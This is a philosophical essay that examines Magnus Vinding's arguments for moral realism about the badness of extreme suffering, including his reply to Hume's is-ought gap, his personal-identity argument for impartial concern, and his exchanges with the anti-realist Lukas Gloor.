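# Magnus Vinding's moral realism about the badness of suffering

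## Vinding's first case for moral truths, 2014 to 2018

Magnus Vinding is a writer on ethics who holds that extreme suffering is bad by its nature, whatever anyone thinks of it, and that its badness gives everyone a reason to prevent it. By extreme suffering he means suffering so unbearable that the sufferer cannot consent to it. He has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen and in 2020 co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, an organisation concerned with severe suffering in all sentient beings. He reports on his website that he left it in 2026 to do independent research. Sentientism's *Magnus Vinding*, a short online profile, describes him as an atheist with a naturalistic worldview, which means that if there are moral truths, he has to find them in the natural world.

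Vinding's two most relevant books are *Moral Truths* (2014) and *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). *Moral Truths* argues that moral questions have true answers. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* argues for giving special priority to reducing suffering, and one of its chapters makes the case from moral realism. Between the two books, Vinding changed his mind about happiness but not about moral truth.

### Realism and its rivals

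Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, last revised July 2026) defines it more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts, as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and that at least some of them are true. Only some accounts also require the facts to be independent of human thought and practice. Vinding's view requires this independence, because he thinks agony would be bad even if everyone approved of it.

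Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such truths, so ethics rests on attitudes, goals or conventions. An older edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes noncognitivists, who think moral claims do not purport to report facts, from those who think they do. For a noncognitivist, "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing, somewhat as a groan expresses pain. An error theorist thinks the sentence is meant to state a fact but always fails to, because there are no moral facts. Moral relativists, the main target of *Moral Truths*, think the sentence can be true, but only relative to a moral code or a culture.

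### Can one deny moral truth consistently?

Vinding's 2014 argument starts with truth in general. Anyone who asserts that there are no facts is asserting that as a fact, and so refutes himself. The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives a fuller version in a lecture on relativism. If all truths are relative to perspectives, then either this claim is itself true only from the relativist's perspective, and everyone else may ignore it, or it is true absolutely, and at least one truth is not relative. Relativists usually reply that the argument begs the question. Lockie (2003) defends it against that reply in *Relativism and Reflexivity*, but grants that weaker kinds of relativism do not refute themselves.

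That exception covers nearly every moral anti-realist. Boghossian says that the worry does not obviously apply to relativism about a single domain. A chemist can believe in facts about boiling points and in none about duty without contradicting herself. One might object that if nothing is wrong, then torture is not wrong, which is itself a moral verdict. She can answer that "not wrong" here does not mean "permitted", just as someone who denies that numbers are green has not said that they are some other colour. So the self-refutation argument establishes that there are facts, but not that any of them are moral. It works against someone who rejects moral truth because "everything is just opinion", since that view would also rule out facts in physics.

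Vinding argues that moral relativists cannot consistently say what anyone should do. The philosopher Martin Kusch, discussing Boghossian's work, shows how a relativist restates a moral claim. "It is morally wrong of Otto to hit Mary" becomes "According to moral code M1, it is morally wrong of Otto to hit Mary". The new sentence only describes M1, so Otto can agree with it and go on hitting Mary because he lives by another code. A relativist who tells him that he ought to stop, whatever his code, has abandoned relativism. The familiar argument that everyone ought to tolerate other moral codes because codes differ has the same problem, since its "ought" also applies to people whatever their code.

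Vinding is right to disagree with such people, and Boghossian does too. In *Relativism about Morality*, he distinguishes two versions of moral relativism, finds one coherent but implausible and the other unintelligible, and concludes that there must be at least some objective moral truths.

But many anti-realists make no universal claim. A woman might say that she abhors torture, that she will work to stop it and try to win others over, and that she does not think any fact makes her attitude the correct one. She is stating her values and acting on them, and it is hard to find a contradiction in that. In his lecture, Boghossian says the real choice is between absolutism and nihilism, with nothing interesting in between. She can agree with the nihilist about moral facts and still keep her values. *A Call for Scientific Purity* attributes roughly this position to Axel Hägerström, a Swedish philosopher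 of the early twentieth century. He denied that values need a metaphysical justification, but on his theory people could still judge acts good or evil by the normative systems they have inherited.

A noncognitivist has to explain why "lying is wrong", if it only expresses disapproval, makes sense inside "if lying is wrong, then so is getting your brother to lie", where nobody is expressing disapproval of anything. But this is a difficulty about what moral sentences mean, and failing to solve it does not make anyone inconsistent. Vinding can fairly say that the woman who abhors torture has no reason to give a torturer who does not share her feeling. She can persuade, bargain or use force. Some people will find that intolerable, but it is a smaller problem for her view than Vinding's charge suggests, since a torturer who is indifferent to moral truths will not stop for a realist either.

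### The scale of experience

The positive half of *Moral Truths* rests on the claim that experiences lie on a scale from bad to good, and that what matters is to be as high on it as possible. The idea has a long history among utilitarians. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Vinding cites, found it impossible to attribute goodness or badness to life considered merely as movements of organised matter. He concluded that whatever is ultimately desirable in life must belong to consciousness, and that consciousness is not desirable so far as it is painful. A more recent essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, comes very close to Vinding's view. It says that how good an experience feels "slides on a continuous scale", much as the goodness of events does, and uses this similarity to defend a realism on which moral value is part of nature.

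The idea of the scale combines several claims of different strength. Hardly anyone will dispute that being burned feels worse than a warm bath. It is less clear that every experience fits on one line, with grief, nausea and boredom differing only in how far down they lie. It is a further claim that height on the line is the only thing that matters. Many people conclude from Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that would give its user a lifetime of wonderful but illusory experiences, that they also want to really do things and know people. They may be wrong, but the existence of the scale does not show that they are, because one can rank experiences by how they feel and still care about something else.

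The ranking also doesn't explain why I should care where you are on it. My toothache is low on my scale, and that seems to give me a reason to see a dentist, but it's a separate question whether it gives you a reason to drive me there. Rachels (1998) starts from a similar point to Vinding's in *Hedonic Value*, but argues separately that pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter no matter whose they are.

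Vinding later rejected the scale's equal treatment of happiness and suffering. On a single line, going from agony to relief and going from contentment to bliss are both movements upward. If what matters is being as high as possible, then a contented person who could be ecstatic lacks something important in the same way as a person in agony, though to a lesser degree. This symmetry suited classical utilitarianism, the moral theory Vinding held at the time, which says that we should maximize happiness minus suffering and give the two equal weight.

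A ranking of experiences does not by itself yield classical utilitarianism. To add up happiness and subtract suffering, one also needs a zero point and a common unit, and the observation that some experiences are better than others supplies neither. Suppose an hour of torment has a value of −1, an hour of feeling nothing in particular 0, and an hour of bliss +1. One hour of torment and two of bliss then total +1, so a world containing only those hours is better than an empty one. If the hour of torment instead has a value of −1,000, the order of the three states is the same, but the total is −998, and that world is worse than an empty one. A person could even give the torment lexical priority, meaning that no number of hours of bliss could outweigh it. Someone could therefore keep the order of the 2014 scale and reject classical utilitarianism.

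### From "is" to "ought"

Vinding's case still faced the best-known objection to any attempt to find morality in the facts, the is-ought gap, which is the claim that no statement about how things ought to be follows from statements about how things are. It goes back to David Hume, who found it "altogether inconceivable", in a passage that Boston Review reproduces, how "ought" could be deduced from relations entirely different from it. The magazine gives the example of Virginia, who will drown if no one pulls her from the River Ouse. The claim that someone ought to pull her out adds something to that fact, and Hume wanted to know where the addition came from.

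In *Moral Truths*, Vinding answers that an "ought" must rest on what is, since nothing else exists for it to rest on. He is right that if there are values, they are part of reality, and a naturalist like him cannot put them anywhere else. But anti-realists can accept this without giving up their views. An error theorist can agree that nothing exists outside reality and still hold that reality contains no "oughts". Another kind of anti-realist can agree that an "ought" rests on what is, namely people's wishes and conventions, which certainly exist.

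He also uses "rest on" where Hume wrote about deduction. A legal duty rests on facts about parliaments and courts, but one cannot derive what anybody morally ought to do from a description of parliaments and courts alone. Even if every true "ought" is grounded in some fact, there may be no valid argument from a neutral statement of that fact to the "ought".

Critics made much the same complaint about the writer Sam Harris, whose book *The Moral Landscape* reached similar conclusions. The philosopher Brian Earp reduces Harris's case to two premises: morality is about improving the well-being of conscious creatures, and facts about their well-being are accessible to science. It follows that science can determine what is moral, but all the moral content comes from the first premise, which is a philosophical claim and not a scientific finding. In *Clarifying the Landscape*, an essay from the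 same year as *Moral Truths*, Harris called his book's subtitle about science an albatross and said he had meant to show that moral truths exist. This resolves the dispute over what counts as science but adds no support for the first premise.

Vinding's version depends on the same point. If some experiences really are bad, and not merely disliked, then some facts about what is are already facts about value, and there is no gap to cross between the two. The scale of experience has to establish this, because someone who doubts that there are values can accept that nothing exists apart from what is and go on doubting. A definition will not settle the matter either. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, a philosopher who defends a related realism, writes in her *Précis of The Feeling of Value* that what is intrinsically bad is worth avoiding, all else being equal. On that definition, calling something bad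 implies an "ought" of sorts, but a sceptic can still ask whether pain is bad in that sense or only feels awful. By 2020 Vinding had made the disputed claim, that suffering ought not to exist, an explicit premise.

### Leaving classical utilitarianism

At some point before 2018, Vinding became a negative utilitarian, someone who thinks the aim is to minimize suffering rather than to maximize the balance of happiness over suffering. His several accounts of the change differ slightly.

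Vinding's earliest account of his change of view is an aside in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, a 2018 essay in which he doubts that human preferences are definite enough for a machine to follow precisely. He uses himself as an example of how easily a moral view can change, saying he had switched on "a modest amount of information", which consisted of some arguments he had not considered before. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) described "a long and resistant process of examination" and said that the answer was not the one he wanted. As a classical utilitarian, he had rejected the arguments for focusing on suffering out of hand. When someone objected that his theory would approve of torturing one person for a great enough gain in the happiness of others, he would reply that this could never be the best option in practice. He now calls that reply a cop-out, since it leaves the torture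 right in theory. Mainly, he says, he had avoided the subject and given almost no thought to how bad suffering can get.

The two accounts can both be true if there were only a few arguments but Vinding resisted them for a long time. Another of his essays, *Priorities for reducing suffering*, fits this explanation. In it, he credits David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, with having "very slowly" eased his optimistic mind into prioritizing suffering. Pearce also promises ever better states of happiness, and Vinding thinks he might never have come to prioritize suffering without that cheerful prospect.

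Vinding (2023) writes in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that he had been a classical utilitarian mainly because he wanted to be consistent about death. He had reasoned that death is bad because it means less sentient life than there would otherwise have been. Failing to create a happy person also means less sentient life, so he thought it must be just as bad, and that leaving the universe unpopulated would be in some ways the moral equivalent of genocide. He now rejects this argument because he thinks death is bad due to the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, and a person who never exists has no preferences to frustrate. He no longer thinks death is bad because sentience stops, since that also happens every night when people fall asleep.

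Vinding's old reasoning was an inference about death, not an observation about experience, and he later found a fault in the inference. This helps him, because a realist who thinks that value is evident in experience would be in an awkward position if the evidence itself had changed. The other half of his explanation, that he had avoided thinking about the worst suffering, helps him in a similar way, because it means he had avoided the evidence more than misread it.

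Vinding remained a moral realist. In a footnote to the 2018 essay, he writes that its view of preferences, which is that they shift and have no hidden essence to extrapolate, is compatible with moral realism. People discover truths about the universe that were never contained in their preferences, often by overcoming a preference for comfortable beliefs. The same could hold for value, in which case his own conversion was a discovery.

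Vinding did revise his view of what experience establishes. In *Suffering and happiness*, Vinding (2020) calls it a mistake to treat bads as negative goods, as people may do when they place both on a single scale. Giving a joy-inducing drug to someone who is already untroubled seems less important to him than giving anaesthesia to a surgery patient, even if the drug has no drawbacks. He also cites findings from psychology and neuroscience that pleasure and pain are distinct kinds of experience. He need not deny that happiness is good. As he writes in the introduction to the 2020 book, one can think that the good things in life are intrinsically great without thinking that they justify more extreme suffering in the world.

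Still, the revision creates a problem for Vinding, because other realists who start from experience have kept the half of the view that he gave up. Rachels thinks that a severely painful experience gives its subject evidence that it is bad in some way, and that similar considerations, along with analogy, support the goodness of all pleasures. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, holds that, by definition, some conscious experiences are intrinsically good and others intrinsically bad. Both are careful and consider the same sort of evidence as Vinding, who was on their side for some years. If he could be wrong for so long about how happiness weighs against suffering, then that weighing, at least, is not something people simply see. He has to argue for it, as he does with the drug and the anaesthesia, and an anti-realist can accept the same arguments as a way of finding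 out what she cares about.

The claim that agony is bad has broader support. Vinding accepted it both as a classical utilitarian and as a negative utilitarian, and the realists who disagree with him about happiness accept it too.

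## The 2020 argument that suffering ought not to exist

In the fifth chapter of *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding rests his moral realism on two premises. The first is that suffering is bad in itself and has normative force, meaning it gives a reason to act. The second is that the badness and normative force of extreme suffering are greater in kind than those of anything else. Together they imply that we ought to minimize extreme suffering. The first premise can be true without the second, because agony might give everyone a reason to stop it even if a great enough joy sometimes gave them a stronger reason to do something else.

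Vinding defines suffering as an overall bad state of feeling at a given moment. A climber with aching arms is not suffering in this sense if she is enjoying the climb. Suffering therefore feels bad by definition. In the first premise, Vinding makes the further claim that a state that feels this way ought not to exist, and that this is a fact about the state.

### How a sufferer would know

Vinding thinks people learn that suffering ought not to exist by suffering themselves. Anyone in extreme suffering, he writes, will be forced to conclude that the state truly ought not to be, and he believes that even beings without concepts realize this in some preconceptual way. They do not infer the badness from anything else. He compares it to the colour red, which nobody can know without having seen it. Arguments can make his premise plausible, but only experience can confirm it, much as physicists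 had theoretical reasons to expect the Higgs boson before any experiment found it.

Vinding cites several predecessors. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal" for help. The psychologist Richard Ryder thought that the justification of a moral theory has to end somewhere, and that it ends with the reality of pain. The political scientist Jamie Mayerfeld, whose definition of suffering Vinding follows, wrote that suffering "cries out for its own abolition". Mayerfeld finds this obvious and says he cannot supply an argument for it. These reports do little to settle whether people observe the badness of suffering directly or merely share a very strong aversion to it, because one would expect such reports in either case.

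Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, then writing as Sharon Hewitt, worked the idea out in much more detail in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008). She argues that badness just is a quality of how some experiences feel, and that we get our concept of badness from feeling it. This explains how value could be objective and still exist only in minds. In a world without experiences nothing would be bad, but if someone is in agony, her agony is bad whatever she or anyone else judges. The view also offers realists an answer to the old question of how anyone could find out about moral facts. *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, an essay critical of such views, treats the claim that we have special access to the value of pleasure and pain as central to them. The essay also targets the claim that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Vinding's argument does not need that second claim,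 and he says that his view is compatible with other things having value too.

Anti-realists describe the experience of pain differently. Hewitt quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, one of her advisors, who says that a creature in pain unreflectively takes the sensation as a reason to stop it, and that the badness depends on this attitude. She also quotes Christine Korsgaard, who says that pain is less horrible for someone who can stop fighting it. Korsgaard argues that this is why lying down or taking a tranquilizer helps, even though the sensations do not change. Hewitt accepts that we consider some elements of pain bad only because of how we react to them, but thinks that another element is bad in itself.

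Vinding's definition gives him a quick answer to Korsgaard. If lying down makes a pain stop being horrible, then the overall state has changed and may no longer be suffering. Street is harder to answer, because she can agree that agony is horrible and say that its horror partly consists in the creature's own judgement of it. Vinding replies to sceptics in general that asking him for proof is like asking for proof that red is a colour. But people who have suffered disagree about whether they felt an objective "ought", and sighted people have no such disagreement about whether red is a colour.

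One reviewer of the book objected that anger can feel just as compelling. When a man pushes into a queue, the urge to hit him may seem undeniable, yet one ought not to hit him. Hewitt's account suggests a good reply. We can be wrong about the person we are angry at, but the badness of a feeling belongs to the feeling itself. The unpleasantness of being angry would then be bad, but it would not show that the man deserved to be hit. Still, this reply assumes that a feeling is a reliable guide to its own value, which Street doubts.

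Vinding also calls his view a fallible hypothesis, which seems at odds with his claim that the badness of suffering is undeniable to the sufferer. He explains that "the map is not the territory", meaning that any theory describes the world in concepts less rich than the world itself, and he thinks moral realists have too often presented their theories as infallible gospel. He welcomes correction. Presumably he means that the sufferer cannot deny the experience, but that his own description of it may be wrong. This distinction is sensible, but his realism is part of the description, so it may be wrong too. He and Street agree that agony is awful to undergo. They disagree about whether "ought not to exist" describes the agony or a creature's attitude to it, and it is not obvious that anyone could tell which by experiencing agony.

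### Lines and vectors

With the first premise, Vinding answers Hume more specifically than he did in 2014, because he names the fact on which an "ought" is supposed to rest. He says the claim that suffering by its nature ought not to occur is about both how the world is and how it ought to be. He thinks we have to accept an is-ought gap only if we first assume that no state of the world has normative properties of its own, and he rejects that assumption.

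Vinding illustrates this with mathematical vectors, which, unlike lines, have a direction, as arrows do. Someone who listed the contents of a diagram and mentioned only lines would leave out the arrowheads, which are as much a part of the diagram as the lines. Vinding thinks people who say that the realm of facts contains no "ought" make a similar omission, because a complete description of agony would include its direction, which is away from itself.

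The comparison shows that a plain fact can also have a direction, but not that this direction can be an "ought", as Vinding needs. A compass needle points north, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to go north. An anti-realist can agree that agony has a direction, since every creature in agony tries to escape it, and still deny that this push is an "ought". *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* identifies the assumption that divides the two sides, which is that no property can be both descriptive and normative. Rawlette thinks pain is a counterexample. She argues that without such experiences, we might still avoid things, but we would have no idea what it is for something to justify avoiding them.

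Vinding's statement about suffering already contains an "ought", so it doesn't conflict with Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be deduced from an "is" alone. Vinding would say that a neutral description of agony leaves something out. If he is right about the experience, this is a good reply.

### A reason for everyone

Even if the sufferer does feel a real "ought", it might be an "ought" only for her. The 2014 scale of experience left this question open, and Vinding has several replies to it.

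Vinding starts by pointing out that the badness of suffering exists wherever someone feels it. I cannot feel your agony, but it is still there in your brain, and like any other fact it is a fact for me as well as for you. This is true, but a fact for everyone can still give a reason to only one person. If Anna has promised to meet Ben at noon, everybody can know about the promise, but only Anna has a reason to turn up. Vinding's argument therefore requires the sufferer to feel "this ought not to occur" and not merely "I ought to get away from this".

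Hewitt argues that the impersonal version is the accurate one. When we are in pain, she says, we feel that anyone who could help has some reason to, not just that we have a reason to help ourselves. Katz (2008) likewise writes that reasons based on suffering seem to apply to others who can end it. Hewitt adds that the felt quality is too simple to contain a reference to any person or action. It is only a degree of "ought-to-be-ness" or "ought-not-to-be-ness". Actions become relevant later, when we learn what causes such feelings, and then it matters who can prevent a pain, not whose pain it is. She concedes that introspection will not settle the question and that people's theories may influence what they find by it. But a feeling too simple to refer to the sufferer is also too simple to refer to everybody else. The lack of any reference to who should act is a reason to doubt that the feeling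 concerns the sufferer alone, but it hardly proves that strangers have a reason to help.

Vinding next replies that it is inconsistent to treat the same thing differently depending on whose it is. He thinks that saying agony is bad when I have it but not when you do is like saying that two plus two equals four for me but not for you. He quotes David Pearce, who reasons that no one has a special place in the world according to science, so what is bad for me is bad for anyone, anywhere. The eighth-century Buddhist scholar Shantideva similarly argued that he should remove other people's suffering because it is suffering like his own. Vinding notes that this argument needs no theory of personal identity. Even if two people are fundamentally separate, one can find it inconsistent to give one person's suffering more moral weight than the other's.

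The charge is fair against someone who thinks his own pain matters more than everyone else's, and not just to him. It is less effective against an egoist who thinks each person has a reason to prevent only their own suffering, because she applies the same rule to everyone and claims no special status for herself. To answer her, Vinding has to question her distinction between her own suffering and other people's.

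### John1 and John2

Most people draw that line where one person ends and another begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, it seems that I am justified in having a special concern for some future person only if he will be me. Vinding thinks that personal identity cannot justify this limit. In his short book *You Are Them* (2017), he had asked what follows if we give up belief in any non-physical soul, and the 2020 chapter relies on the answer. He accepts reductionism about personal identity, the view that a person is only a series of connected mental states, with no further self.

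Vinding's main example is a man called John, whom he calls John1 at a moment of extreme suffering. John1 feels that this state ought not to exist, so he acts, perhaps by pulling his hand out of a fire. But acting takes time. By the time the hand is out, John1's moment has passed, and the action benefits John2, a slightly later state of mind in a slightly different place. John1 cannot act in time to spare himself, so if his suffering gives him a reason to do anything, it is a reason to help a state of mind other than his present one.

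Vinding then asks why John1 should have a reason to spare John2 but not Mary, who will be in agony at the same time as John2. John1 experiences neither John2's agony nor Mary's. Vinding thinks nobody can give a satisfying explanation. In his view, John1 merely understands the importance of helping John2 more clearly and directly than the importance of helping Mary. A person who is unmoved by the extreme suffering of others is therefore making the same mistake as a person who is unmoved by the prospect of his own.

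Memory is an obvious candidate for the difference. John2 will remember being John1, and John1 expects to become John2, while neither is true of Mary. Vinding doubts that this is morally relevant, because we would not think a stranger's suffering mattered more in itself if she shared more of our memories. Hewitt makes a similar point with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a series of cases, surgeons replace more and more of Parfit's cells with copies of Greta Garbo's, until in the last case they replace them all and the patient who wakes up is plainly not Parfit. If pain gives a reason only to the person who will feel it, then either the patient's later pain stops giving Parfit a reason to prevent it at an exact number of replaced cells, or the reason fades gradually as the number rises. Hewitt sees no evidence for an exact number, and she thinks the gradual version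 is as arbitrary as caring more about one's future self if he will be wearing a shirt of a similar colour.

Another candidate is the body, or at least the brain. Vinding imagines that someone's two brain hemispheres have become disconnected and that each now has its own stream of experience. He finds it implausible that the left hemisphere would then have less reason to prevent suffering in the right one. He asks why the lack of a connection should matter between two skulls if it doesn't matter inside one. For his argument, the case only has to be possible in principle, whether or not it happens to real patients.

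I think most readers will find the divided brain example less persuasive than the one about John, because the two hemispheres still have much in common.

The two hemispheres share a body and a past, and a surgeon might one day reconnect them. Someone who thinks the left hemisphere should go on caring about the right may be thinking of those ties, which strangers do not have.

The idea that nobody owns suffering is much older than Parfit. Shantideva wrote that "all sufferings are ownerless" and concluded that if we should prevent any of it, we should prevent all of it.

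### Could an egoist accept all this?

Lukas Gloor, who has defended moral anti-realism at length in writing, raised an objection with Vinding in an online discussion. He accepts reductionism and finds it one of the most persuasive arguments for altruistic goals, but he thinks someone can accept it and still coherently have egoistic goals. Egoism is less well defined than it looked, but an egoist can still make any judgment calls needed about which future beings count as her.

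Vinding answered with a choice between two buttons: one gives you a new pair of shorts, and the other prevents 100 years of torture for someone who is another person in one sense but, on this view of identity, is you in another. He asked whether we would really call it "perfectly coherent" to take the shorts. He granted that many selfish goals, such as starting a company, are much easier to defend, partly because pursuing them often benefits other people.

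Nearly everyone will agree that taking the shorts would be monstrous, but it is harder to see why it would be incoherent. The person who takes them need not believe anything false about brains or selves. She may know that no deep fact separates her from the victim and simply care about the states of mind that continue her own, as people care about their home towns without thinking that anything deep sets those towns apart. If suffering has the normative force that Vinding finds in it, she is ignoring a reason. But this assumes the first premise, and the example doesn't give Gloor an independent ground for accepting it.

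A commenter in the same discussion made a more radical objection. If I exist only for the present fraction of a second, I will be gone before my actions can bring me any pain or pleasure. The commenter concluded that this view, which some call empty individualism, leads to nihilism. Open individualism is supposed to avoid the problem. Qualia Computing's *One for All and All for One* (2019) defines it as the view that there is only one subject, who is everyone at all times, and traces it back to the Upanishads. On that view all suffering is mine, so even an egoist should want to prevent it. The commenter recommended acting as if open individualism were true, even if it is very unlikely, because the alternative provides no guidance on how to act.

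Vinding identifies equally with both views, which he regards as expressing the same truth with different definitions of "same person". That makes the objection more pressing, because a choice of definition cannot create a reason to help anyone. He reasons that because John1 has a reason to help John2, and there is no deep difference between John2 and Mary, John1 has the same reason to help Mary. But one can also reason in the other direction that if John1 has no reason to help Mary, and there is no deep difference between her and John2, then John1 has no reason to help John2 either.

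Reductionism does not settle whether to run the argument forwards or backwards. Vinding can reply that the backwards version assumes I have a reason to prevent only the pain that I will feel, which he denies. He can also say that hardly anyone believes its conclusion, since most people think it a real mistake to be indifferent to being tortured tomorrow. This makes his argument strong against ordinary egoists, who care about what happens to them tomorrow, but against someone who did not care, he could only appeal again to what suffering is like.

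Korsgaard objects to the argument's picture of persons. As Vinding reports her view, we cannot make sense of ethics if we think of persons purely as separate moments of consciousness, because moral deliberation seems to require an agent who lasts. Qualia Computing takes the opposite position, that raising a hand is an event at a particular time and place and that no entity lasting decades performs it. Vinding grants that our ordinary notions of personal identity matter in practice. This is compatible with his argument, since John may need to think of himself as a lasting agent in order to plan, but that would not show that only his own future suffering gives him reasons.

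### If we want to avoid suffering

Vinding also explains his view using Immanuel Kant's notion of a hypothetical imperative, which tells people what they ought to do if they have a certain goal. For example, if you want to catch the train, you ought to leave now. Hardly anyone finds this kind of "ought" mysterious. Vinding suggests that the duty to reduce extreme suffering has the same form, "if we want to avoid extreme suffering, we ought to act in certain ways", and that the "if" is always satisfied because avoiding extreme suffering is truly in our interest.

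The argument depends heavily on the word "our". Each sufferer wants her own suffering to stop, but it doesn't follow that each of us wants everyone's to stop. Vinding says in a footnote that he means the collective "we" of his arguments about identity, so this version cannot persuade anyone unconvinced by the case of John and Mary. He also gives an impersonal version, in which states of extreme suffering are bad and carry normative force wherever they occur. That version doesn't need the collective "we", but it restates the first premise and is no longer hypothetical.

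Hewitt uses reductionism to reach the same conclusion about other people's suffering and becomes a classical utilitarian. She finds an "ought-to-be-ness" in pleasure as direct as the "ought-not-to-be-ness" in pain, and she thinks value can be added up like pencils. Vinding complains that she does not address the many arguments against treating happiness and suffering symmetrically. But reductionism can seem to support her view. Many people accept a painful operation for later enjoyment, yet think it wrong to hurt one person for another's enjoyment. If the boundary between persons has no deep importance, a utilitarian can say the second trade is no worse than the first.

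Vinding could draw the opposite conclusion. If John1 and John2 are as distinct as John and Mary, then John2's enjoyment does not compensate John1 for his agony any more than Mary's would, and trades within a life become as doubtful as trades between lives. Reductionism implies that the two kinds of trade should be treated alike, but it doesn't settle whether either is acceptable.

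## The dispute with moral anti-realists

Vinding thinks it matters in practice whether people accept moral realism. Suppose a woman concludes that she ought to give away much of her income to prevent suffering, but also believes that ethics is ultimately arbitrary. Vinding asks what would stop her from switching to a more convenient view as soon as this one became too demanding. A realist who did the same would at least have to persuade herself that the convenient view was true.

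Vinding supports this with psychological research. In an experiment by Young and Durwin (2013), participants prompted to think along moral realist lines were twice as likely to donate to charity as those prompted to think along anti-realist lines, and also twice as likely as a control group. The comparison with the control group suggests that the realist prompt increased giving, not that the anti-realist prompt reduced it. Vinding also cites Rai and Holyoak (2013), who found that people were more likely to cheat after exposure to arguments that right and wrong are subjective and depend on culture than after exposure to the view that morality is objective.

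These results are weak evidence about lasting commitment. A prompt shortly before a request for money tests the effect of a passing thought, whereas Vinding worries about convictions that people have to keep for years, when doing so requires sacrifice. Psychologists have also failed to reproduce many priming effects from that period. And if belief in moral facts makes people act on their morals, it presumably also has this effect on people whose morals Vinding thinks are badly mistaken.

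Some anti-realists are committed to reducing suffering. Lukas Gloor told Vinding that disvaluing all suffering is a natural next step for people looking for meaningful life goals, and that both of them had taken it. Vinding opens his chapter on realism with a quotation from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who says we should all agree that conscious suffering should be minimized, and adds in a footnote that Metzinger is not a moral realist. Such people's concern about suffering keeps them from changing their views for convenience, just as parents who doubt that any fact requires them to love their children still love them when childcare is expensive.

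Realists can also avoid a demanding view. In *Moral Anti-Realism*, a summary of a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gloor (2022) points out that realists should probably move towards the views of other knowledgeable and careful reasoners. Anti-realists have reason to do so only if those reasoners share their most fundamental intuitions. Few moral philosophers think that preventing extreme suffering takes priority over everything else, so a realist who finds Vinding's conclusion too demanding can cite their disagreement as evidence against it. An anti-realist who has made preventing extreme suffering her life's goal can't appeal to that disagreement so easily. Vinding was already a realist when he was a classical utilitarian, yet he avoided thinking about how bad suffering can get.

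Vinding recognises that the possible effect of moral realism on people's motivation does not bear on whether it is true. He says he is a realist because he thinks some consequences truly are better or worse than others, and that this possible effect is just an additional reason to share his view.

### How many moral truths does a realist need?

Vinding and Gloor argued about realism in the comments under the first two posts of Gloor's sequence. Gloor last updated both posts in January 2022 and had finished the sequence by April of that year.

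In the first post, Gloor was interested only in kinds of realism that would make a difference to people already trying to do good. One of them, which he called the One Compelling Axiology, would be a complete theory of what is good or bad for any being and of what it means to help others impartially, including which beings count and whether it is good to create happy people. Gloor would accept that such a theory exists if nearly all philosophically inclined people arrived at the same one under ideal conditions, with as much time as they liked and a superintelligent adviser to answer their questions.

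Vinding asked why the theory had to be so specific, and why it would not be enough if everyone accepted a simple principle like "reduce unnecessary suffering". Gloor granted that his criteria might be too strict. But he thought realism would be rather trivial if it meant only that some social arrangements lead to more well-being than others, which Sam Harris also argues.

Vinding replied that the principle has enormous practical consequences. Many people have argued that it requires veganism, and one could even use it to argue against colonising space. He doubted that a more detailed theory would give much more guidance, because people are often so uncertain about the effects of their actions that the differences between theories hardly matter. He also asked Gloor to imagine that mathematicians agreed only on simple arithmetic, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and that everything beyond it was as unsettled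 as the Riemann hypothesis. It would still be true that 2 + 2 = 4, and he saw no reason why the harder questions should have to be answered before one could accept realism about mathematics.

Gloor and Vinding used "trivial" in different ways. For Gloor, a principle is trivial if it adds nothing to what altruists already believe. Vinding was thinking about how differently people would live if they followed it. Altruists may already accept "reduce unnecessary suffering", for example, which would make it trivial in Gloor's sense, but following it could still put most farms out of business.

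The arithmetic comparison shows that unanswered moral questions are no evidence against others having answers, but not that any moral claim is true in the way that 2 + 2 = 4 is. Even unanimous agreement wouldn't settle this, since people might agree only because they share an aversion. Gloor concedes in a note to a later post that his own test has this weakness. People who oppose "unnecessary" suffering also disagree a good deal about what is necessary. A cattle farmer, a vegan and a classical utilitarian may disagree about whether a hamburger, or a billion happy lives on another planet, makes some suffering necessary. Vinding acknowledged that the argument about space depends on what one counts as necessary.

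Commenting on the second post, Vinding separated two questions that he thought Gloor had conflated: whether any states truly matter morally, and whether every moral question has a single correct answer. One can answer yes to the first and no to the second. He said there may be no fact about which of two similarly severe episodes of suffering is worse, though both are bad. After another commenter pressed Gloor on the same point, Gloor restated his position. He wrote that an anti-realist can say a world of torture is worse than a world of flourishing, because that is a reasonable way to use the word "worse", but need not think that this states a fact that holds regardless of anyone's standards.

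By 2022 Gloor summarized his view as "Morality is 'real' but under-defined". Vinding defended a similar view in these comments, and the two would agree about most practical cases. But this modest realism is much easier to defend than the second premise of the 2020 argument, that extreme suffering is worse in kind than anything else. Vinding calls this premise correct, not merely plausible. Many thoughtful people reject it, so he can't defend it by pointing out that nearly everyone agrees, as he does with "reduce unnecessary suffering".

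### A brain that disvalues its own state

In the second post, Gloor compares moral questions to a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Claims about the duck can be true or false, such as whether its beak is closed, but there is no point in asking whether the drawing is really a duck. Similarly, someone who thinks morality is about making the world better for all beings will conclude that we have obligations to farmed animals, while someone who thinks of it as a hypothetical contract between people may not. Gloor concludes that interpretations always add something to reality.

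Vinding said the comparison fails because nobody thinks one way of seeing the drawing is truer than the other, whereas we have compelling reasons to prefer "minimize suffering" to "maximize suffering". He is right, but hardly anyone proposes to maximize suffering. Gloor's example was a disagreement between two moral outlooks that both have serious defenders, and his anti-realism doesn't imply that all outlooks are equally good.

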